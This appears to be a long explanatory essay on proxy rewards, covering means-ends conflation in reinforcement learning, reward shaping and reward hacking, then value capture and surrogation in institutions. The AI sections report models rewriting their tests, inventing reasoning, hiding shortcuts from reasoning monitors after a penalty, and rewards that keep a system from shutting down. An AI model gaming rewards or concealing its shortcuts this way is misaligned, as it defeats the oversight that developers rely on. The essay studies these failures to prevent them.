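Here r is the reward at each step and r\* is the highest average reward per step that any policy, or way of behaving, can achieve. Subtracting r\* stops the sum from growing without limit, though later steps also need a very slight discount for the sum to converge. V(s) is therefore how much more or less total reward a system will collect starting from s than if it earned r\* at every step.

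Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when developers use a proxy reward, r̂, that mixes reward with value. By their definition, r̂ conflates the two to degree β if

c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V

for some positive c, any k and some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The constants c and k only change the scale and the zero point of the scores, which makes no difference to which policy scores best. When β is 1, the system earns a state's full value just for being there.

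Marklund and colleagues built a very small example to show that even slightly conflating means with ends can lead to the worst possible behaviour. Such conflation sounds harmless or even helpful because states with high value are usually on the way to the goal.

### A goal, a costly step and a long wait

The example has three states:

- In the common state, the reward is 0. When the system tries to leave, it succeeds with probability ε and otherwise has to try again.
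- At the step, the reward is −1. The system can stay there or move on to the goal.
- At the goal, the reward is M. The system then goes back to the common state.

With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a system that always tries to move spends an average of 15 turns in the common state, then one at the step and one at the goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 in those 17 turns, or about 1.12 per turn, which is the best any policy can do. A system that never leaves the common state averages 0, and one that stays at the step averages −1, the worst possible result.

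Now suppose the developers want to encourage the system to take the step, so they score it at x instead of −1. Staying at the step earns x every turn, while going round earns (x + 20) ÷ 17. Staying is better whenever

x > (x + 20) ÷ 17, which means x > 1.25

A proxy that gives 20 points for the goal and 1.3 per turn for the step will train a system to stay at the step forever. Each turn, the system will earn 1.3 points on the proxy but −1 by the true measure, so the developers would have done better with a system that did nothing.

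It takes surprisingly little conflation to push the step's score past this limit. In the table, value is measured from the common state.

| | Common state | Step | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Value | 0 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| Proxy: 87% reward, 13% value | 0 | 1.3 | 19.9 |

The step is worth almost as much as the goal because it is only one move from the goal, so mixing in 13% of the value is enough to give the step a positive score. On this proxy, staying at the step earns slightly more per turn than going round (1.31 against 1.24), but its true average is −1, compared with 1.12 for going round.

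The failure occurs when the degree of conflation, β, reaches roughly ε + 1/M. If the goal is worth 1,000 (M = 1,000) and the system leaves the common state only once in 1,000 tries (ε = 0.001), a β of 0.2% is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that in their example, however small the degree of conflation, the policy that scores best on the proxy is actually the worst if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

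### When this is likely to happen

Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment dangerous. The first is a very rewarding goal that the system can visit only rarely. The second is a useful step that the system can repeat at will, although the step's true reward is well below average.

Changing ε shows how much the first condition matters. If ε is 1, the system can leave the common state at once and reach the goal every third turn. Even a proxy made entirely of value would then do no harm, because the system would score 6.67 a turn on it by going round and 6.33 by staying at the step. The second condition matters too, because a system that could not stay at the step would have nowhere to get stuck, and if the step were about as good as the average, staying there would lose little.

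Both conditions could easily hold in medicine. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, who may wash their hands or check locks again and again. Therapists often ask such patients to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer and longer. Suppose the AI earns a reward each time a patient resists for a minute. Cured patients leave, and the AI earns nothing more from them, so it can score best by setting one-minute exercises for ever.

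They also apply the idea to switching an AI system off. If people want a system to shut down, preparing to shut down is a useful step. But a system that earns reward for preparing can collect more of it by never finishing, so a reward meant to make the system stop can keep it running. This differs from the usual argument that AI systems may resist shutdown because they need to keep running to reach their other goals.

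The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general result to later work. They also think their definition of conflation is too strict for real systems, since a reward function learned from data is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They show that a slight error can be disastrous, but not how often this happens. Planners can still use the two conditions as a check by asking, for every step that earns a reward, whether the system could keep repeating it without ever reaching the goal.

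### Learning rewards from people's choices

Developers often learn a reward function from people's choices because writing one by hand is hard. This can produce the same error of rewarding a means as the end. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she likes them, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

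In a common method, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, people compare two short clips of a system's behaviour. A program then looks for the reward function that best explains their choices. It assumes that

probability of choosing the first clip = σ(R₁ − R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards within each clip, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This assumption leaves out what happens after the clip ends, which people usually care about. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a more realistic model, in which people add the value of the clip's last state to the rewards within it.

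Suppose people choose as this model predicts, but the program uses the common assumption. Each pair of clips shows two different moves from the same starting state, so people choose according to the values of the states where the clips end. The program treats the difference between those values as a difference in reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, the reward function it learns is the value function plus a constant, which means β is 1.

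In the three-state example with ε = 1/15, the trained system then gets stuck at the step whenever the goal is worth more than about 1.08. This covers almost every goal worth reaching, since a goal worth less than 1 would not justify the step. If the clips are longer, the program learns a mixture of reward and value, but Marklund and colleagues still expect severe misalignment.

Limited data would not remove the error. When the goal is worth 20, people who choose as the model predicts would prefer reaching the step to waiting in the common state in all but about one in 19 million comparisons. A realistic number of choices could not show how large the difference was, but it would leave little doubt that people preferred the step.

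A program can avoid the error by using the right model of how people choose. Marklund and Van Roy show that if people take the future into account as their model describes, an agent can work out people's goals even when people's beliefs about the future are wrong. But people may not follow this model exactly either. Marklund and colleagues warn that it may be too difficult to separate ends from means perfectly, and even a small remaining error can cause the failure.

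Developers can also have people compare clips that are the same length and end in the same state. The future after each clip is then the same, so people can only be choosing between the rewards within the clips. This works like the substitution test for final value. The assistant could ask Alice whether she would still choose the vegetables if the ice cream were just as healthy.

### Ladders, boats and bicycles

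The best-known cases come from games and simulations, and most are old. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with reward functions learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. The learned reward function gave points for reaching the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Two conditions made this reward dangerous, since nothing limited how long the agent could stay on the ladder and completing the level ended the game.

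Private Eye, another of the games, is a less clear case. The agent moved left and right beneath a window where a suspect was hiding, and collected points without catching him. Sometimes it jumped towards him and missed. Marklund and colleagues think the learned function also gave points for near misses, which is a different error because a near miss is not a step towards catching the suspect.

Developers have made the same mistake when writing rewards by hand. In a boat race that Amodei and Clark described in 2016, the designers wanted the agent to finish laps quickly and gave it points for hitting targets along the course. It kept circling to hit the same targets and never finished a lap. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for getting closer. It learned to circle the goal, collecting points each time it approached.

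These are examples of real behaviour, but nobody measured the degree of conflation in them, so they support the general mechanism better than the claim that a slight error is enough.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Rewards for progress are still useful because they help a system learn much faster. Adding them is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell found a way to do it without changing the best policy (*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, 1999).

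Their method gives every state a number, called its potential, that estimates how promising the state is. When the system moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the potential and γ is the discount, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The system gains points when it moves to a more promising state and loses them when it moves back.

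For a bicycle, the potential could be the negative of the distance to the goal, so it rises as the bicycle gets closer. The table shows one loop, without discounting, that starts and ends 100 metres from the goal.

| Part of the loop | Reward for approaching only | Reward for the change in potential |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m to 80 m | 20 | 20 |
| 80 m to 90 m | 0 | −10 |
| 90 m to 100 m | 0 | −10 |
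| Whole loop | 20 | 0 |

Any loop ends at the same potential, Φ, where it began, so its gains and losses cancel. With discounting, the extra rewards over a whole run add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, because each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once. This total is the same whatever the system does, so it cannot change which policy is best.

The same method fixes the three-state example. Suppose the common state, the step and the goal have potentials of 0, 10 and 20. The system gains 10 for reaching the step, nothing for staying there and 10 more for reaching the goal, then loses 20 when it returns to the common state. The average reward is still −1 for staying at the step and 19/17 for repeating the full cycle.

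A designer could use the value function as the potential. The best move from each state would then earn 1.12 on average, while staying at the step would earn −1. Using value to set rewards does harm when the system is rewarded for being in a state, but not when it is rewarded only for the change in value. The AI therapist's developers could likewise reward an increase in the longest time that a patient can hold off and deduct points if that time falls, so that repeating a one-minute exercise would earn nothing.

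Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward for moving between states that is not based on a potential may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Wiewiora (2011) showed that, for several learning methods, adding a potential has the same effect as giving the system better initial estimates of how good each action is. A potential therefore serves more to guide the system's search than to define what is good.

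In practice, many engineers do without the guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which tests the method on a running humanoid robot, notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler rewards. This is reasonable when people can watch the robot and see whether it is running or just waving its legs. It is riskier when the true result takes years to appear. Designers may also find it hard to express their advice as a potential, and even a close estimate can lose the benefit. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and colleagues (2024) on rewards that score each move against the best one. The exact scores preserve the best policy, but agents trained on learned approximations did poorly.

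### Reward hacking in language models

Potential-based reward shaping guarantees only that the best policy under the original reward remains the best. It doesn't help if that reward is a poor proxy, as it often is for language models. People, another AI model or an automatic checker may score a model's answers, and any of them can give a bad answer a high score. Reward hacking means scoring well on the training reward while doing worse at what the designers wanted.

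Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, group the hacks by what the model exploits.

| What the model exploits | Example |
|---|---|
| Surface features of an answer | Length, flattery or an authoritative tone |
| Steps that nobody checks | Invented reasoning in front of a correct answer |
| The judge | Wording that plays on a scoring model's biases |
| The environment | Rewriting the tests that check the model's code |

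Conflating means with ends is only one reason training can reward the wrong behaviour. A model can also earn reward by rewriting the tests so that its code passes, which is not a step towards working code. Wang and colleagues point out that most automatic checkers, which can seem safer than human judgement because they are objective, check only the final result. A model that guesses an answer and makes up the reasoning can earn as much reward as one that solved the problem.

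They explain all this with the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. What people want has many parts, and a single score has to leave some of them out, so good and bad answers can receive the same score. Strong training then steers the model toward the bad answers that are easier to produce. This usefully describes how hacks arise, but their claim that hacking is inevitable is too strong, since some measures stay reliable even under strong training.

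Wang and colleagues also review evidence that a model which learns to exploit one scorer may deceive people in other tasks, and that later safety training does not always remove this behaviour. If so, developers should fix even loopholes that look harmless before they continue training.

Models can learn these tricks without being taught. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which cheating arose spontaneously in almost every training set-up. When models graded their own work, they found the exploit by chance and used it more once it was rewarded. When the reward was a proxy metric, cheating was rewarded from the beginning and became the dominant approach. The researchers also recorded how many training steps a new exploit took to become a model's usual one. Developers could use the same measurement to decide how often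 to inspect a training run.

### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on yes-or-no legal questions. They trained it on a proxy reward that gave points for citations, legal jargon and length, whether or not the answer was right. During training they also tracked the true reward, which was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, but they did not train on it.

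During training, the proxy rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero. Their correlation also stayed near zero and ended at −0.020. A good proxy should have a correlation close to 1 with the true reward.

Sahoo and Shenk then tested the model on 320 other questions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
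| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct answers, out of those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |

The model had mostly stopped answering. It could write at most 256 tokens (pieces of words) and was instructed to put its answer at the end. The proxy kept rewarding more words than would fit, so the model filled the space and often ran out before it reached the answer. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether it had also learned to avoid committing to an answer. A test with a higher token limit would help to settle this. The 65.7% is weak evidence that the model could still answer the questions, because it comes from only about 35 answers.

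The true reward was also a poor warning sign. By the figures in the table, its average would have fallen only from about 0.10 before training to 0.03 afterwards, even though the model had almost stopped being useful. The drop was small because guessing scores zero on average, the same as not answering. Tracking the share of questions answered would have revealed the problem much sooner.

Sahoo and Shenk chose a bad proxy on purpose, and the correlation was low throughout, so their experiment doesn't show a good measure breaking down under optimization pressure. The model's accuracy was also no better than chance to begin with. The experiment is better evidence about how to monitor training than about how often real training goes wrong. Developers who want to use the correlation as a warning should check it before training starts and again as training continues.

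### Google's accidental penalty

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Developers may be tempted to penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that Google once did this by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

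Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives results from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

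If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones would have risen about fourfold, from 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the wording would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model less open about its shortcuts, but weaker evidence that the penalty caused more of them, since models often find new shortcuts as training goes on.

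The written reasoning was a useful measure of cheating because the model's reward did not depend on it. Once the penalty made the reward depend on the reasoning, training changed what the model wrote more than what it did. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

A model's written reasoning may be an unreliable guide even when nobody has penalised it. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked to. When developers find a shortcut in the reasoning, it is safer to repair the test or task that allowed it and to check the finished work for shortcuts the model did not mention.

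## Noticing when people come to value the measure itself

Developers can read a reward function to find out what an AI system is being trained to pursue, but it is harder to find out what the people who run a programme value. They may come to value a measure gradually, without anyone deciding that they should, and sometimes without any reward for it. Nguyen calls one form of this "value capture". Psychologists and accounting researchers have studied related changes in experiments, and the political theorist Langdon Winner described how something similar can happen to a whole institution.

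### Three conditions for value capture

According to Nguyen, value capture happens when:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. Their surroundings, often an institution, present them with an explicit statement of some value, usually a simplified or numerical one.
3. They take on that statement unchanged, and it comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

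The friends who skipped the opera to get their steps in meet all three. They presumably cared about health and company in ways they would have found hard to explain. The wristband gave them a step count, and they planned their evening around it. Nobody had to force or trick them. People buy step counters to motivate themselves to move, and Nguyen still calls it capture when they choose it knowingly.

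The third condition allows for ordinary proxies. Nguyen imagines using a Fitbit because he wants to feel less stiff and clumsy after too much time at a laptop. After a few months he asks whether he feels better and moves more easily, and he keeps, changes or drops the step target accordingly. This is not value capture, because he still has the proxy under what he calls reflective control. It is also not capture when a future immigration lawyer looks for a highly ranked law school because she will need the influence, but would accept a lower rank for better training in activism. Planners can't do without proxies, so they need to know whether anyone reviews the proxy and whether the review could end with dropping it.

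People can be captured and still describe their values as before. In Nguyen's example, an academic continues to say he cares about truth and understanding, but he judges each of his articles by its citations and starts to write more like the ones that were cited often. Nguyen calls this application capture. The measure changes how the academic applies his values but not how he states them, so a survey asking staff what they care about would not detect the change.

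### Law schools and the Human Development Index

Nguyen's main case comes from *Engines of Anxiety*, a study of the *US News & World Report* law school rankings by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the rankings, American law schools had different missions, such as research, corporate law or serving poor communities nearby. Applicants read about the schools, visited them and had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants relied on them to choose. A school that kept an unusual mission usually fell in the rankings and then lost donations and applicants, so most schools gave up their missions and worked to improve what the ranking formula counted, chiefly new students' grades and test scores and graduates' employment rate.

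The administrators may not have changed their values, because they would have had to chase the rankings either way. The applicants are better evidence of capture. Some were only being practical, since employers also look at rankings, but Espeland and Sauder thought most cared about the rankings themselves. They based this partly on online discussions, which probably attract the applicants most preoccupied with rank, so "most" may be too strong.

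The Human Development Index, which the United Nations uses to rank countries by quality of life, is a cleaner case because no money depended on it. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found that the committee behind the index had published a long report alongside the ranking, explaining that quality of life has many dimensions and that the ranking grossly oversimplified them. Governments largely ignored the report and put great effort into moving up the list. They had been warned of the flaws and had no concrete reward for ignoring them, which is close to what a test for real capture requires. The case isn't quite conclusive, since a minister who privately thinks little of the index may still enjoy announcing a better rank to voters.

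### What people give up and what they gain

Nguyen objects to value capture because people outsource the work of deciding what to value, and so end up with values that fit them badly. He borrows an account of that work from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks people learn what to value by trying a goal for a while, noticing whether life under it is absorbing or dull, and adjusting. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried, like most beginners, to move up the standard scale of difficulty, and it made him miserable. He then began looking for elegant routes and trying to climb them with as much control as he could, and came home from trips rested and happy. If he had let the scale define what he valued in climbing, he might have concluded that he was bad at it.

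Nguyen doubts that it would be enough for institutions to choose better measures, because a measure that works across a large institution has to leave out what only local people know. He takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides, and a hide was enough land to support a family. It was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, and only people who knew the area could say how large it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can record acres and add them up, but the total does not show how many families the land will feed. A king who gave every soldier ten acres would have treated some of them far better than others.

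Nguyen is undecided about whether choosing one's own values is good in itself. He claims only that people who help shape their values usually end up with values that suit them better. If he is right, the harm should be greatest where people's circumstances differ most, as in education or friendship, and small where nearly everyone needs the same thing.

Defenders of ready-made measures have two good replies. First, measures motivate people. The game designer Jane McGonigal argues that points can make monotonous tasks fun, and someone who has wanted to exercise for years and finally does so with a step counter has arguably gained control over their life. Second, shared measures let people who have little else in common work together and explain their decisions to one another.

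Nguyen accepts both replies. He thinks a single, rigid target is worth its drawbacks for things like vaccination rates and carbon emissions, where millions of people have to coordinate. But even a target that a group sets for itself has drawbacks. In a slightly fictionalised example, he joined a campaign to protect the humanities at his university. The members agreed to ask for 5% more academic posts and, over a longer period, a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen also wanted to press for more creative work, but nobody could think of a way to track it from year to year, so the members left it off the list. He suggests setting some values for everyone and leaving others to small groups or individuals, much as a federal country divides up its laws. A health ministry could require every hospital to count infections in the same way and let each one work out what makes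 a good consultation.

The point about motivation is a better argument for using a measure than for coming to value it for its own sake. People can chase a number wholeheartedly for three months and still ask at the end whether it is doing them any good.

### Points that changed a choice of ice cream

Case studies cannot easily separate people who value a measure from people who follow rewards, but experiments allow more control. In *Medium Maximization*, Hsee and colleagues (2003) studied what they call a medium, a token such as points or money that people receive for their effort. A medium has no value of its own, but people can trade it for something they want.

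In the best-known experiment, which AcaWiki's *Medium maximization* summarises, one group of students chose between two short tasks, each of which earned a gallon of ice cream. A second group had essentially the same choice, except that the tasks earned points that they could exchange for ice cream.

| | Six-minute task | Seven-minute task | What students chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No points | Vanilla | Pistachio | About three quarters chose six minutes |
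| Points | 60 points, enough for vanilla | 100 points, enough for pistachio | More than half chose seven minutes |

Most people prefer vanilla, so the longer task meant more work for a less popular flavour. The points could only be exchanged for the ice cream, yet adding them raised the share of students choosing the longer task from about a quarter to more than half.

Hsee and colleagues say that a medium can mislead people in three ways. It can make an option look better than it is, as 100 points did here. It can make an uncertain outcome look certain, as when people are sure to get points that only buy a chance of a prize. And it can hide diminishing returns, because points may rise steadily with effort while the things they buy improve less and less. This last effect is common in research, where a laboratory's tenth paper on a question adds one to its count, just as the first did, but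 people usually learn much less from it.

Students in the ice cream experiment may have assumed that a product requiring 100 points was better or more expensive than one requiring 60, as it usually would be in a shop. That reasonable inference would explain the result without any particular attachment to the points. However, three other studies in the same paper found similar effects. Spiller and Ariely (2020) also cite work by a second team, van Osselaer, Alba and Manchanda, for the same general conclusion that a medium draws people's attention away from what they will finally consume. That work adds support, though it did not repeat the ice cream experiment.

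### Earning more chocolate than people could eat

Ten years later Hsee and three other researchers asked whether people go on earning after they have enough. In real life it is hard to say how much is enough, because people may be saving for retirement or for their children. The experiments in *Overearning* (2013) removed these reasons to keep earning.

Chicago Booth Review's *Why You’re Working Too Hard* (2013) describes the experiment, in which participants listened to pleasant piano music at a computer. They could interrupt it by pressing a button that played a noise like sawing wood, which stood for work. High earners received a chocolate for every 20 presses and low earners one for every 120. Participants could eat their chocolates afterwards, but they knew from the start that they could not take any away.

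The high earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3. The low earners earned 2.5. Hsee and colleagues conclude that people work until they are tired rather than until they have enough, which they call mindless accumulation. They describe the amount of work as about the same at either rate, but judging by the averages this is only roughly true, since 10.7 chocolates took about 214 presses and 2.5 took about 300. The high earners needed only 86 presses for the chocolates they ate, so they listened to the noise about two and a half times as often as they had to.

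Some of the surplus may have been sensible, since people who don't know how hungry they will be might want a few spare chocolates. A second experiment addressed this by using jokes instead, shown on a screen over a fixed three minutes. Participants had to sit through every joke they had earned, so if they earned too many, the jokes went by too quickly to read. The ideal number was about 6.6. People who went straight to work earned 11.3, while those who were first asked how many they wanted earned 6.9 and said they were happier afterwards. Preventing people from earning too much also made them happier.

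People failed to ask what the chocolates were for, and a single question was enough to correct most of the error. This is not value capture, and nothing suggests that anybody came to love chocolates for their own sake. People who run a programme can make the same mistake with a measure they understand well. Before a team starts improving the accuracy of a diagnostic system, it could write down the level of accuracy beyond which further gains would stop helping patients.

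### Surrogation

Accounting researchers use the term surrogation for something closer to value capture. A company that wants satisfied customers might measure satisfaction with a survey. A manager surrogates when they start to act as though the survey score were the satisfaction itself. The idea draws on a theory by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, who argued that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing the switch. A manager trying to judge whether customers are satisfied might answer with the survey score instead, because it is easier to find.

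Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, ran two experiments on how pay affects surrogation, the tendency to treat a measure of a strategy as if it were the strategy itself. Participants surrogated more when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategy than when it depended on several. They also kept favouring the measure after the bonus for doing so had ended. If they had favoured it only for the money, they should have stopped at that point.

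In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013), the same researchers found that people surrogated less if they had chosen the strategy themselves. To their surprise, they did not find that deliberating about the strategy helped unless people also made the choice. They conclude that taking part in the choice appears to be both necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation. One null result is weak evidence for "necessary", since deliberation may help by an amount too small for that experiment to detect. Still, the finding is a useful warning to managers that consulting staff at length may not reduce surrogation if the managers make the decision themselves.

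Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, tested the effect of pay separately. Eighty online workers each played the manager of a city's water plant and chose one of nine treatment plans. All nine met the safety standard, but the plans that saved more money produced dirtier water. Half the participants received fixed pay and the rest received a fifth of the savings. On a scale from 1 to 9, the average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with performance pay, a difference of about one standard deviation.

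That effect is large, but the experiment cannot show that people stopped considering water quality. Participants could have known exactly what the cheaper plan would do to the water and still chosen it for the money. Akinyele also told half the participants that the city council was rigid and controlling, and the other half that it was flexible. This made no significant difference (6.03 against 5.58). With 40 people in each group, though, the experiment was likely to detect only a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so workplace culture could still have a smaller effect.

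*Surrogation*, a later study of measurement and mental effort, found that people surrogated when a measure was merely present, even though nobody paid them to improve it. It also found support for the idea that treating the measure as the objective takes less mental effort than keeping the two separate. If so, planners cannot prevent surrogation just by keeping targets out of people's contracts, because a number on a weekly dashboard may be enough to cause it.

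Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2024), in *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, scanned people's brains as they read phrases describing measures or strategies. Regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones were also more active for measures than for strategies. People with more brain activity and slower responses were less prone to surrogation, which is treating a measure as if it were the objective. These results fit the theory that a measure is easier to think about than the objective behind it. The scans give planners little to act on, and the link with slower responses is only a correlation. People who cared more about the task may have both thought harder and surrogated less.

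Asking people to explain their decisions is an easier way to make them think. Strategic Finance's *Let Me Explain!* reports an experiment by Jeremiah Bentley in which people distorted their decisions less to suit a measure when they also explained their choices in writing. A programme could ask for a few sentences with each major decision on what good that decision should do.

### From the laboratory to the ministry

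The best-known company case is Wells Fargo, an American bank that wanted long-term relationships with its customers and measured those relationships by how many products each customer held. Staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. The accounting researchers Michael Harris and William Tayler present this as an example of surrogation in an article reprinted in the NZ Herald. They recommend using several measures because this reminds people that no single number is the whole strategy. NC State ERM Initiative's *Preventing Metrics from Replacing Your Strategy* reports that the bank has since replaced its single standard with various customer-centred measures.

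The Wells Fargo case is weak evidence that people confused the measure with the good it stood for. A clerk who secretly opens an account in a customer's name can hardly believe that it deepens the relationship. Senior managers may have believed in the number, but the clerks were mostly protecting their jobs. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don’t Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* objects to Harris and Tayler's whole approach because it excuses the people in charge, and compares it to blaming speedometers for drunk driving. The objection is fair about responsibility, but the choice of measure can still affect behavior. In the experiments, people behaved differently when the researchers changed only the number of measures or who had chosen the strategy.

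Experiments like these are better at showing which of two arrangements is worse than at showing how large the problem is in a real institution. Students working for ice cream, or online workers playing a manager for a few dollars, have little at stake. More importantly, participants have no long-standing devotion to an imaginary company's strategy, so researchers cannot observe them losing it. A doctor is devoted to her patients and sees them every day, which should offer some protection. But she may also work under the same measure for 20 years, among colleagues who all talk in its terms. The effect could therefore be smaller or larger outside the laboratory. Hsee says of the overearning research, "We’re not claiming our result directly applies to real life".

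Much of the evidence on surrogation also comes from a small group of researchers. Tayler co-wrote both papers with Choi, the brain-imaging study and the article about Wells Fargo. Akinyele's experiment is a separate test, but only of the effect of pay, which is the part that ordinary self-interest explains most easily. A large organisation could easily test the advice to let people help choose the objective by giving randomly chosen teams a real vote on theirs and comparing their decisions with those of other teams a year later.

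### Reverse adaptation

An institution can change its ends even if nobody in it comes to value a measure for its own sake. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Langdon Winner called this reverse adaptation. He argued that in large technical systems people often adjust their ends to suit the means they already have, rather than choosing an end and adapting their tools to it. An organisation that has finished its original task looks for a new mission that fits its equipment and skills. It may promote demand for what it can supply, or use its influence over the officials who are supposed to direct it. Technical standards, such as speed and efficiency, spread to parts of life where people would once have thought them out of place.

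Suppose a government builds a large computing centre to reduce deaths from malaria. The centre is very good at screening molecules, but the places with the most deaths mainly need clinics and bed nets. Over several years the centre's aim becomes "faster molecular discovery," and its directors choose diseases that suit the method. Every scientist there may still care about malaria. Each decision is reasonable given the equipment, and the directors never decide at any single meeting to abandon the original aim.

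Winner's argument is an interpretation of how large organisations behave, and it is difficult to test because sensible specialisation can look the same from outside. A centre that is good at screening molecules should probably do that and leave bed nets to others. The change goes wrong when the directors stop describing their work as one way to reduce deaths and start treating discovery as success in itself, so nobody asks whether the money would save more lives elsewhere.

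It can also resemble the revising of ends that Dewey recommended, but the reason for the change is different. A medical team that changes its aim after seeing patients suffer has learned something about its end, whereas the computing centre has learned only what its computers are good at. A reviewer can ask whether people would have thought the new aim worth this much money if they did not already own the equipment. Mill's point that a means can rightly become an end also applies, but the directors would have to say what is good about the new aim apart from its suiting them.

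### Signs a reviewer can check

Value capture, surrogation and reverse adaptation leave similar signs in a programme's records. The signs below follow from Nguyen's and Winner's accounts. Each is a reason to look more closely but can have an innocent explanation.

The easiest sign to check is whether people still mention the good that the measure stands for. A reviewer should read the reasons people gave for the last 20 or so decisions about money and staff, rather than mission statements, which application capture leaves unchanged. In a programme to improve cancer treatment, some of those reasons ought to mention how long patients live or how they feel. If they all refer only to tumour response, people have probably come to value the measure itself. Colleagues do use shorthand, so the reviewer should also pick a few decisions and ask what each was meant to do for patients, which someone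 who was using shorthand can answer at once.

Another sign is that nobody on the team can say what would count against the measure. A team that still thinks critically about its measure can describe a result that would make it change course, such as a follow-up trial in which patients with a good tumour response lived no longer than before. It can usually also remember when it last changed the measure and why. A team that has come to value the measure itself tends to answer that the measure is the industry standard, or that a low score would show that the team needed to work harder. The second answer treats every possible result as a reason to pursue the measure further. Some measures have earned trust, and a team need not constantly doubt them, but it should still know what evidence that trust is based on.

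The most telling sign is that people drop options that would raise the good but not the measure. To find it, a reviewer needs to see both the proposals the programme funded and those it rejected. Take a medical AI programme that reports how many new drugs it discovers. Its staff might learn that a cheap old drug works against a second disease, or that a common treatment does nothing and doctors should stop using it. Either discovery would make people healthier without adding to the count. One rejection proves little, since the proposal may have been too expensive or poorly designed. A run of rejections, with weaker drug projects winning each time, is hard to explain otherwise. If the files contain no such proposals, the staff may have stopped thinking of them or learned not to bother. The reviewer can ask several people privately what they would do for patients with the same budget if nobody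 were counting drugs.

None of these signs distinguishes people who believe in the measure from people who are only doing what their managers reward. Where pay or promotion depends on the number, the reviewer can ask one department to suspend that link for six months, while still giving staff credit for other kinds of good work. Staff who were only following the incentive should soon return to the work they think matters, and the remedy is then to redesign the incentive. If they carry on as before, the reviewer should show them evidence of where the measure no longer matches the good, and give them a real say in what to aim at next.

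## Judging progress in longer life

People may want extra years for their own sake or for what they can do with them. Anyone who runs a programme to lengthen life has to decide how much weight to give each reason, because that affects how they should count a year spent ill.

### What death takes away

Most philosophers who think death is bad say it deprives people of good things they would otherwise have had. Nagel (1970), in *Death*, points out that being dead isn't unpleasant, so death can be bad only because of what a person loses. One objection is that nobody is left to mind the loss. Nagel replies with the case of an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him as contented as a well-fed baby. He doesn't mind, but most people would think something terrible had happened to him, because of the life he could have been living.

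Nagel thinks biological survival is valuable only as a condition of other goods. He says almost everyone would be indifferent between dying today and falling into a coma today, then dying in twenty years without waking up. Danaher (2017) also treats survival as a condition in *Building a Postwork Utopia*, where he says that continued life is usually what makes every other good thing possible. But Nagel thinks conscious experience is good in itself, enough that life can be worth living even when its bad parts outweigh its good ones.

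If Nagel is right, a year of illness has some value as long as the patient is awake and aware. Someone who values years only for what people do in them will value a year in bed much less. On either view, a year in a coma adds no value, although it counts in full towards life expectancy.

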